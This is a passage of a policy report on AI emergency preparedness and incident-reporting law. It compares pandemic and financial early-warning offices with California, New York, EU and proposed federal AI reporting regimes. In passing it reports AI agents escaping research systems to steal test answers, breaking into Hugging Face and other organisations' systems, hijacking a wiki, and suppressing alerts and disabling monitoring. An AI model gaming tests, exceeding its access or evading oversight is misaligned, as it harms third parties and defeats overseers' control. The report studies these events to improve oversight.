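Officials have partly adopted the recommendations on drills and plans. CISA ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. The exercises and the playbook dealt mainly with ordinary cybersecurity, not with a laboratory losing control of its own model. The Super Intelligence Force has taken on two more of the ten recommendations. Michael is building a reporting channel, but for companies rather than worried employees. The force's report, due in February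 2027, should set out what the federal government is responsible for.

Other ideas have not gone further than bills. Wasil and colleagues wanted government auditors to work inside AI companies, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at every American nuclear plant. The FRONTIER Act would instead require licensed outsiders to report at least every six months. No agency appears to have started regular interviews with developers' staff, and companies still mostly decide for themselves how to protect their models' weights.

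In the scenario, a safety team fears that a model will soon be able to hack its way out of the company's research systems. This is less speculative than it was in 2024. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI hacked their way out of its research systems to get the answers to a test, though they did not try to take over anything larger.

### A plan is not an office

No bill of 2025 or 2026 appears to propose an AI office like the one for pandemics. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary would be permanent, but would mainly review reports and oversee assessors. The closest bill on planning is S. 501, which Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced in February 2025. According to congress.wiki (2025), a site that summarises legislation, the bill would give the Health Department 180 days to send Congress a plan for public health threats from AI misuse. The main concern is that people could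 use AI to make biological weapons or to design viruses and bacteria that resist treatment. The plan would set out roles and goals, identify gaps and explain how to measure progress. The Senate referred the bill to its health committee the day Budd introduced it, and nine months later it had gone no further.

Such a plan would be useful, and the deadline is an advantage over the vaguer AI bills. But a permanent office would have staff who can receive a warning at any hour, notice when a plan is out of date and call the person responsible for carrying it out.

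In 2016, President Obama's staff wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of dangerous diseases, with questions for officials to ask at each stage. The Trump administration did not follow it in early 2020, and an official later called it dated and superseded. The Biden administration wrote another playbook, which went to the National Security Council (NSC) in 2025 as the pandemic office was closing. In *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a former official told NOTUS that the new administration had probably retrieved the playbook, but the former official did not know whether anyone was following it. In July 2026, American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, filed Freedom of Information Act requests to find out which plans the government was using.

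### The global health security directorate

A new NSC directorate for global health security and biodefence helped produce the 2016 playbook. Obama had created the directorate after the West African Ebola epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people. It had no basis in statute, so each president could reorganise it at will.

The first Trump administration disbanded the NSC's global health security directorate in May 2018. Beth Cameron, its first head, later wrote that this had left the country less ready for COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who ran the directorate that absorbed many of its staff, replied that the experts had kept working on the same problems in a leaner organisation. Both may be partly right, because a merger can keep the experts and still leave no senior person who works only on outbreaks. President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021. It had no staff left after its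 head, Gerald Parker, resigned in July 2025, and a year later the White House appointed a single bioresponse director to the NSC.

### The pandemic office in law

Congress tried to make the arrangement more permanent after COVID-19. A December 2022 law created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in the White House, and Wasil and colleagues offer it as a model for AI. They say its job includes detecting biological threats. However, under the U.S. Code section on OPPR, the director's primary function is to advise and to support coordination across the government.

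The director is the president's principal adviser on pandemics and a member of the NSC. The director also gives agencies strategic direction, helps clarify their roles, leads a working group and oversees drills. After those drills, the director must ensure that agencies act on the lessons "to the maximum extent feasible". An AI office would benefit from having the same duty, because many official exercises end with a report that nobody follows up.

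The law is weaker on warnings. Agencies are "authorized" to give the director information, so they can refuse. The director can borrow an agency's staff only if the agency agrees. The law does not require anyone to report a suspicious outbreak to the office, and it sets no deadline for the office to tell the president about one.

The law also does little to keep the office staffed. The president appoints the director without a Senate vote or a fixed term. The director may hire up to 25 people, but there is no minimum.

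### How OPPR emptied

The White House opened the office in July 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general. It took over the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, and Friedrichs also ran the NSC's health security directorate, as HSToday reported. Another of the office's former leaders wrote in Think Global Health that it had more than 20 experts at its peak. NOTUS counted 15 employees in 2024, and the higher figure may include people on loan from other agencies.

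The same article credits the office with leading the domestic response to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu, and with mapping what the government was spending on drugs, vaccines and tests for emergencies. The bird flu response also shows how little authority the office had. Scientists found the virus in American dairy cows in March 2024, when the office was well established, but the Agriculture Department did not order national testing of milk until December. The department, not the office, had power over farms, and many farmers did not want the tests.

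The pandemic office had six staff members left when Trump took office in January 2025, and all had gone by the end of June. NOTUS reported that Parker had led the office. Think Global Health disputes this and says he ran only the NSC directorate. In either case, nobody was in charge of the office by August.

A year later, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the White House brought in Sara Brenner from the Health Department to lead the pandemic office. A former official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". A White House spokesperson answered that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling preparedness together. *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker from the health policy research group KFF, still listed Brenner as director on 10 November 2026. On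 30 November the administration made her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). It is unclear who has run the pandemic office since.

### Did the empty office matter?

KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that the United States mobilised money and people for the 2026 Ebola outbreak about as quickly as for the two previous large outbreaks, and pledged more money early on. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activated its emergency centre two days after laboratories confirmed the first cases, compared with 110 days in 2014 and about ten months in the outbreak that began in 2018.

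This is good evidence that agencies can respond to an obvious emergency without a White House office. But none of the three outbreaks began while OPPR or the NSC directorate was at full strength, so the comparison cannot show how much either would have helped. KFF thought weak coordination between departments could cause more trouble if the outbreak lasted. In May, experts had told NOTUS that agencies were talking to one another, but without the usual structure.

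A permanent preparedness office would probably matter more in an AI emergency than in an Ebola outbreak. The CDC has an emergency centre, trained staff and decades of experience with Ebola, but no agency has comparable experience of stopping an AI agent that has escaped from a laboratory. People might also not recognise an ambiguous test result as an emergency until an expert explained it.

### The Office of Financial Research

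Congress gave the early-warning office for finance more legal protection. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) inside the Treasury to collect data, study threats to the financial system and support the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The office can subpoena data from financial companies. Its director needs Senate confirmation, serves a six-year term and must testify to Congress every year about emerging threats, and no other official may review that testimony beforehand. A levy on the largest financial institutions funds the office, so it does not need an annual appropriation.

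The office has done useful work, including publishing monitors of financial stress, hedge funds and money market funds. Its best recent contribution is a new data collection on repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back. Regulators could already see about $7 trillion of this market. The collection added more than $5 trillion, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. The gap was important because repo lenders had helped bring down Bear Stearns by withdrawing in 2008, but the office took about 14 years to close it.

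The office has been less successful at getting others to act. It sends its warnings to FSOC, which has no duty to answer them. In 2013, at FSOC's request, the office published a study of how large asset managers could spread financial trouble. The industry attacked the study, the SEC took the unusual step of inviting public criticism of it, and FSOC did not designate any of the firms. The office's monitors also did not lead FSOC to act on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

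The staff figures below are full-time equivalents from the office's budget document.

| Fiscal year | Staff | Spending, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 | 70.5 |
| 2022 | 119 | 76.7 |
| 2023 | 134 | 98.9 |
| 2024 | 162 | 119.1 |
| 2025 | 189 | 100.5 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | 85.5 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | 62.0 |

The 2025 figure does not show how steeply staffing fell during the year. The office had 205 employees in January and 109 at the end of September, after many accepted offers to resign, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. The office announced further layoffs in March 2026. In 2018, the first Trump administration had also told about 40 employees that they would lose their jobs, according to a Reuters report cited by Mortgage Professional America.

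The levy did not prevent any of this. Government Executive (2026) reported that the office blamed the latest layoffs on the Treasury's decision to shrink the office's budget, and pointed out that the cuts would not reduce the federal deficit. The savings go to the large institutions that pay the levy. The office was not short of cash. It carried $74 million into fiscal 2026, partly because it collects the levy in advance.

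The levy has done more to protect the office from Congress. Brookings noted that Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills against the office in 2019, 2021 and 2023. If the office had depended on annual appropriations, its opponents could have cut off its funding by leaving it out of a single spending bill. Early drafts of the July 2025 budget law would have eliminated the office, Feldberg wrote in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, but the final law did not.

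### Can a law keep an office staffed?

A court is unlikely to make a president fill an empty office. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president. Anyone who sued would also have to show how the vacancy had harmed them, which is hard to do before a disaster.

If a levy funds the office, the law would need to specify who decides how much of the money to spend. Congress could set a minimum budget by formula, so that a Treasury or Commerce secretary could not cut it. A minimum budget may still fail if the president chooses a director who does not want the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, gets its funds from the Federal Reserve on request, and its acting head requested no money in February 2025.

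A fixed term offers limited protection. The financial office's first confirmed director, Richard Berner, left at the end of 2017, about a year early, and the Senate did not confirm a successor until June 2019. The 2018 layoffs happened during that gap. Congress could forbid a president to fire the director without cause, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the consumer bureau's single director. If the post required Senate confirmation, it would fall under the federal vacancies law, which typically limits an acting official to 210 days and does not apply to OPPR's director. Even that law is a modest safeguard, because the FDA has had a series of temporary heads since May 2026.

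Requiring an office to report to Congress can expose a vacancy, because Congress can easily notice a missed report. OPPR must send two committees a report every two years, and one was due at the end of June 2026, when the office had been empty for about a year. However, the law sets no penalty for missing a report. Congress could require the Government Accountability Office to report publicly whenever the director's post has been empty for 60 days.

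The most useful provision would probably be a minimum staff of career civil servants, with a named deputy who takes over as soon as the director's post is vacant. The office would be safer in a department than in the White House, where staff usually leave with the president they served. It would also be further from the president, but Congress could reduce that distance by giving the deputy the right to take an urgent warning directly to the national security adviser. A determined president could still fire or ignore the staff, as the cuts at the Treasury show, but would have to do so openly.

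### The five questions applied

An AI office modeled on OPPR would hear about many warnings, but nobody would have to report them to it. Changing "authorized" to "required" in its statute would oblige federal agencies to do so. Developers would need a separate reporting duty, and the interviews would help check whether they were complying.

The office would receive serious warnings and alert the president or the national security adviser, who would have no deadline for responding. It would not own the warnings, because it would not decide what to do about them. Triggers could partly make up for this if the president had approved the plans beforehand, since officials could then begin the first steps without waiting for a meeting. A rule requiring the national security adviser to answer each alert in writing within 48 hours would help more.

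The office would have almost no power to give orders. OPPR can give agencies strategic direction but cannot make the Agriculture Department test milk, and an AI counterpart could not make a developer stop a test. The office's plans would have to rely on another body's powers, which is a good reason to combine it with a lead agency.

If the office ignored a warning, its staff would face little more than an awkward hearing in Congress. The pandemic law does require the director to ensure that agencies learn from exercises and real emergencies. A similar duty to review every missed AI warning would at least create a record of who knew what.

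The office would still formally exist after a change of president. With a minimum staff and a protected budget, it would have a better chance than OPPR of being staffed when a warning arrived.

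## State and European laws that name who receives reports

A preparedness office would depend on others to report dangerous models, and Congress has not required AI developers to report them to anyone. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act each require developers to report certain incidents to a named body. Illinois has also enacted reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, and none sets a deadline for the recipient to decide what to do about a frontier model.

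### Which developers and which incidents

SB 53 covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large" and have extra duties. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face a penalty for failing to report.

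The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered cases in which a model acted in ways no user had requested, if this gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final version is narrower because it uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, which requires actual harm except in some cases of a model deceiving its developer.

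The AI Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. Its definition of a serious incident is also broader than California's, and includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In California, damage to property alone counts only if it exceeds $1 billion.

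The reporting deadlines for these developers come from a code of practice published in July 2025, as the Act does not specify a number of days. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has not accepted the code's timetable, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

| Law | Event | Deadline for the developer |
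|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
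| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Follow-up | Every 4 weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

The code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the break-in ended, so a short deadline would not have helped much in that case.

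### Near-misses and test results

None of these laws requires a developer to report a near-miss by itself. The European code comes closest, because a report on a serious incident must include any related pattern the developer has noticed, such as data on near-misses. But a developer that has had 50 near-misses and no serious incident does not have to report any of them.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own initiative and thereby raised the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. This is plausible, but OpenAI could have argued that stealing test answers did not raise the risk of such harm.

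Developers report dangerous capabilities they find in testing through other channels. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office could therefore learn of a danger from an unreleased model before it caused harm, though possibly three months after the developer did. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Signatories of the European code must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a much fuller report on their evaluations by the time a model goes on sale.

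### What happens to a report

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer headquartered in California discovers that one of its agents has escaped its user's control and shut down a French hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. The model is on sale in New York and Europe. If more patients are in danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority by 2 March. Otherwise, it would have to report to New York by 4 March and, because the incident is a serious cybersecurity breach, to the AI Office by 6 March. It would have until 16 March to report to California.

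California's copy would arrive through a portal for developers and the public on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. The office must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public, including the hospital's. It now has at least one specialist to read them, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53. The guide lists the sorting of incident information as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

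After the review, the office may send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but it does not have to send it to anyone. The rule for chemical spills is stricter. Under *Cal. Gov. Code § 8589.7*, the same office "shall immediately inform" a list of agencies when it learns of a hazardous release. California lawmakers could copy most of this duty into SB 53.

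The office cannot order the developer to do anything. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer meets its reporting duty by reporting on time, even if it changes nothing afterward.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and to comply with it. If OpenAI put its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts into that framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty when staff ignored it. The company could still weaken the rule, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

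Employee warnings take a different route from company incident reports. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It does not list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient for these protected reports. The attorney general may share such a report but does not have to. The attorney general could therefore hold an engineer's warning while the Office of Emergency Services holds the company's incident report, with nobody obliged to compare them.

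In New York, reports would go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says developers or the public could submit these reports, which would contain much the same information as California's. The office can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), whereas California's office can make regulations only to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. Like California's office, New York's has no power to halt a model. The state attorney general can sue large developers.

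The department is a promising choice because it has run a similar system since 2017, when it began requiring financial companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. In 2021 it fined the lender Residential Mortgage Services $1.5 million in a case that included an unreported breach, which the department had discovered during a routine examination. The department could enforce the deadline partly because it could examine the company, and New York's AI office will probably need similar access to developers' logs.

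The AI Office has by far the strongest powers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission doesn't have to use these powers and has no deadline for deciding whether to. Even if it recalled a model in Europe, it could not stop a test of that model in San Francisco.

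The public would learn little from any of the three laws. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only annual, anonymised totals. New York's office will also produce annual reports, according to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish incident reports from developers of general-purpose models.

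### A duty to respond that is on hold

The AI Act's duty to respond to reports covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not frontier models as such. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. These duties come close to making the national authority the owner of the report.

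The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported. Until then, the seven-day rule will apply to very little. Developers also have until August 2027 to make general-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025 comply with the Act. The Commission could not enforce the duties on newer models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

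### What developers have filed

No critical safety incident report under SB 53 has become public, and the law's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether any exist. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. If it lists no incidents for a year in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems, legislators will have good evidence that the law defines a critical safety incident too narrowly.

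In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report this if the agents used deception to defeat its monitoring outside a test of that behaviour, and if doing so materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers would most likely dispute that the risk increased materially.

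In Europe, The Next Web has reported that OpenAI filed an incident report about its agents hijacking a German wiki in May. SB 53 did not cover that incident. No fine or recall involving a general-purpose model under the AI Act appears to be public. New York's law has not taken effect, so it has no results yet.

California has learned more by investigating than by waiting for reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of those cases public. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found. If the figures are right,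 more than 50 warning signals stayed out of public view until the state investigated.

The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. No penalty under SB 53 itself appears to be public. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this.

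### What federal preemption would remove

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. The House draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump also acted without Congress in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones.

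A preemption law with the June draft's scope would probably end the duty to send incident reports to California and New York, along with the quarterly summaries of internal risks. The state offices could still accept voluntary reports. Bonta's lawsuit might survive, depending on the law's wording, because it rests on laws that apply to every kind of business. The European duties would remain, so unless Congress created a federal reporting duty, the AI Office would have a stronger legal claim than the federal government to be told about a failure at an American laboratory.

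Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to work out which state to tell first during an emergency. They also point out that a state emergency office has no access to foreign intelligence and cannot act outside its state. Rep. Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the "better way to regulate it is at the federal level".

Opponents reply that a state recipient is better than none. Three years is also a long time when agents can go from finding a message board to breaking into another company in six weeks. Ziosi and colleagues add that California's experience can supply evidence for a later federal law, and that Congress would lose that evidence if it stopped the experiment early.

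The opponents have the better case as long as no federal duty exists, because the burden of duplicate reports is small. California and New York require similar information, and a developer could write both reports in an afternoon. Both states can also accept a federal standard as a substitute, so Congress could create a single recipient for mandatory reports without preempting state law. The argument would change if Congress imposed a broader duty. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require developers to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which neither state does.

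The risk of duplication is that each office might reasonably assume another is dealing with the developer, as FSOC's members could have with Silicon Valley Bank. In the hospital case, three bodies would receive reports within 15 days, and none would have to tell the others. California's list of permitted recipients does not include regulators in other states or abroad. An agreement to share reports within a day and name one lead office would remove much of this risk.

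### The five questions applied

All three laws name who must receive a report, which no federal law does for incidents of this kind. Their weakness is how they define a reportable incident. If California and New York added any unauthorised escape from a test environment to their definitions, their offices would start to receive early-warning signals instead of accounts of disasters.

Apart from California's duty to review, the American laws do not specify who must decide or by when. The seven-day rule for high-risk systems would be a good model for both states and for the AI Office because it sets a deadline for action without prescribing the action.

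Only the European Commission can order a model off the market. California may follow. In November, experts advising Governor Newsom recommended that the state expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the Legislature would have to act on the recommendations.

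In all three places, the penalties apply to developers that fail to report and not to officials who leave reports unread, so little happens if a recipient does nothing. Legislators will at least learn from California's anonymised summary how many reports the office reviewed, and they could easily require it to include how many led to action.

These laws should outlast the officials who signed them, but the duties they impose are less secure. New York's office has the steadiest funding, because large developers will pay a share of the cost of administering their disclosure statements, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. That funding would not protect the office from federal preemption. The European Union is also susceptible to pressure for lighter rules, since its legislators postponed the seven-day duty before any authority had to meet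 it.

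## One national recipient for mandatory reports

From January 2027, a developer whose AI agent causes a death could have to tell offices in California, New York and Brussels, but no federal law clearly requires it to tell a US federal office. Several proposals would send serious AI reports to one federal office, so that companies would know whom to call and one group of analysts would see every case. American banks have reported suspicious transactions to a single office since the 1990s, but that system has suffered from too many reports. Since 2007, most countries have had 24 hours to notify WHO of a potentially dangerous outbreak, though late notifications have been a problem.

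### The October 2026 guidance

The federal government now has a definition of what a developer might report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST (through CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents.

Under the three agencies' definition of a control incident, the limits that an agent breaks can be explicit or implicit, and they define the agent's task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page, the agencies do not regard its obedience as the main cause of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

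Both definitions cover events that occur well before any harm. A control incident counts even if it involves no hacking and affects nobody outside the company, so an agent that makes an unauthorised payment could qualify. California's law would not cover most such events.

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer (2026) says in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to all three agencies. However, no rule requires developers to notify any of them.

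Having three recipients also causes confusion. In its press release on the guidance, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent. An agent that escaped its test environment and did nothing else might therefore count as a control incident under the guidance but not under the press release. This may only be loose drafting, but one office with one form would have avoided it. The White House task force's channel, which Emil Michael is designing, will give companies a fourth place to send a report.

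Officials have also not finished working out the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people that May, listed clarifying them as future work.

### Four proposals

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* is a memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They wrote it while President Biden's reporting order was in force and warned that his successor might overturn the order. They proposed that Congress instead require developers to report test results on dangerous capabilities to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The requirement would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Independent researchers and others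 could report voluntarily.

The bureau would sort the reports and send each one to the agency responsible for that kind of danger. In the memo's example, a company discovers that its new model can find and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems. The company tells the bureau, which passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms the finding and arranges for operators of critical infrastructure to use the same model to find and patch flaws in their own systems.

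The memo's plan comes close to giving every warning an owner. The government's AI safety institute (now CAISI) would take any report that didn't fit another agency. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the president and the National Security Council would take over coordination. But the memo sets no deadlines for these steps, and its plan would not restrict what companies do.

In *Message Incoming*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also published, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader, voluntary scheme. Anyone could report an AI harm or hazard, such as discriminatory software or a model that helps people make biological weapons, to a hub, probably at NIST. People could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and companies that let others see a redacted version of their reports would get better access to the hub's data.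 The staff could follow up credible threats and inform the leaders of several departments. Because the scheme is voluntary, it would miss companies that prefer to keep quiet, though it could run alongside a mandatory one.

The third proposal is the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, who also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Developers would have seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department would decide which models the duty covers after consulting developers and other experts. The department would have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees. This would make it harder for a secretary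 to conceal a warning, but Congress cannot itself stop an AI agent that is out of control.

OpenAI published its own blueprint on 2 June. Khan (2026) reviewed it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint would turn the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law that overrides the states. CAISI, as the centre was then called, would become the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. It would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

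| Proposal | Scope | Recipient | Onward sharing | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS memo | Compulsory reports on dangerous capabilities, plus voluntary ones | Bureau of Industry and Security | To a lead agency for each kind of danger | Lead agencies coordinate a response, with no deadline |
| FAS plan | Voluntary reports of any AI harm or hazard | Probably NIST | To the leaders of several departments | None, though staff may follow up |
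| House bill | Compulsory reports of dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents | Secretary of Commerce | The most serious go to Congress within 48 hours | Tell Congress |
| OpenAI blueprint | "Critical safety incidents" and compulsory evaluations before release | CAISI as the main federal institution | To policymakers, to inform their decisions | CAISI evaluates but cannot block a release |

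*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further than any of these. It proposes that a developer notify one agency within 24 hours. After receiving the report, the agency would coordinate containment, have powers to investigate, and help decide how the developer should change its safety procedures afterwards.

The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, made a similar point about response at the May workshop. It warned governments not to assume that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability" in a presentation available as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum's members have an interest in keeping mandates narrow because they would have to file the reports, but the history of financial reporting largely supports them on this point.

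### The cyber reporting law

Congress has already tried to create a single recipient for a closely related kind of report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 required CISA to write a rule that would require companies such as power and water suppliers to report substantial cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

More than four years later, the reporting duty has not taken effect. CISA missed the statutory deadline for the rule and in July 2026 expected to finish it by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). On 10 November the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

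Defining a reportable incident was part of the difficulty. Khan expects the same trouble with "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's blueprint. Khan adds that if Congress overrode the state laws before the federal system was ready, nobody would have a working reporting rule. An AI statute could avoid some of the delay by copying the October definitions and having them take effect on a fixed date, even if the agency had not finished its detailed rules.

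Even with one national recipient, companies might still have to report the same incident more than once. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's account of the new rule, says that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. To replace those reports, Congress would have to let a report to the new office satisfy the older duties. Healey's *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting to specific public purposes. This would help with AI because a report meant to stop an attack must arrive within hours, while one meant to improve safety standards can wait for a proper investigation.

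### Near-misses and overload

The most contested question about scope is whether developers should have to report near-misses. Hoefer writes that GovAI, an AI governance research centre, recommends expanding reporting to include them and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, however, argues that voluntary channels generally suit near-misses better, and that broad mandatory rules could discourage companies from sharing early-warning signals.

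Aviation provides a good argument for GovAI's side. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A national system for sharing reports of near-misses might well have saved them, and the United States created one soon afterwards.

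The argument on the other side is that a recipient can drown in minor reports. Suppose that developers send an AI office 10,000 reports a year and 1% of them are serious. The office screens them with a quick review that catches 90% of the serious reports but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- Of the 100 serious reports, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 other reports, it wrongly flags 495.
- It therefore flags 585 reports, of which about 15% are serious.

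So although the screen is right about most reports, more than five out of six of its alarms are false. Serious reports are so rare that a small error rate among the others produces most of the alarms. The next table shows the effects of changing the screen. The last row assumes that a second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and makes unrelated mistakes.

| Screen | Serious reports flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are serious |
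|---|---|---|---|
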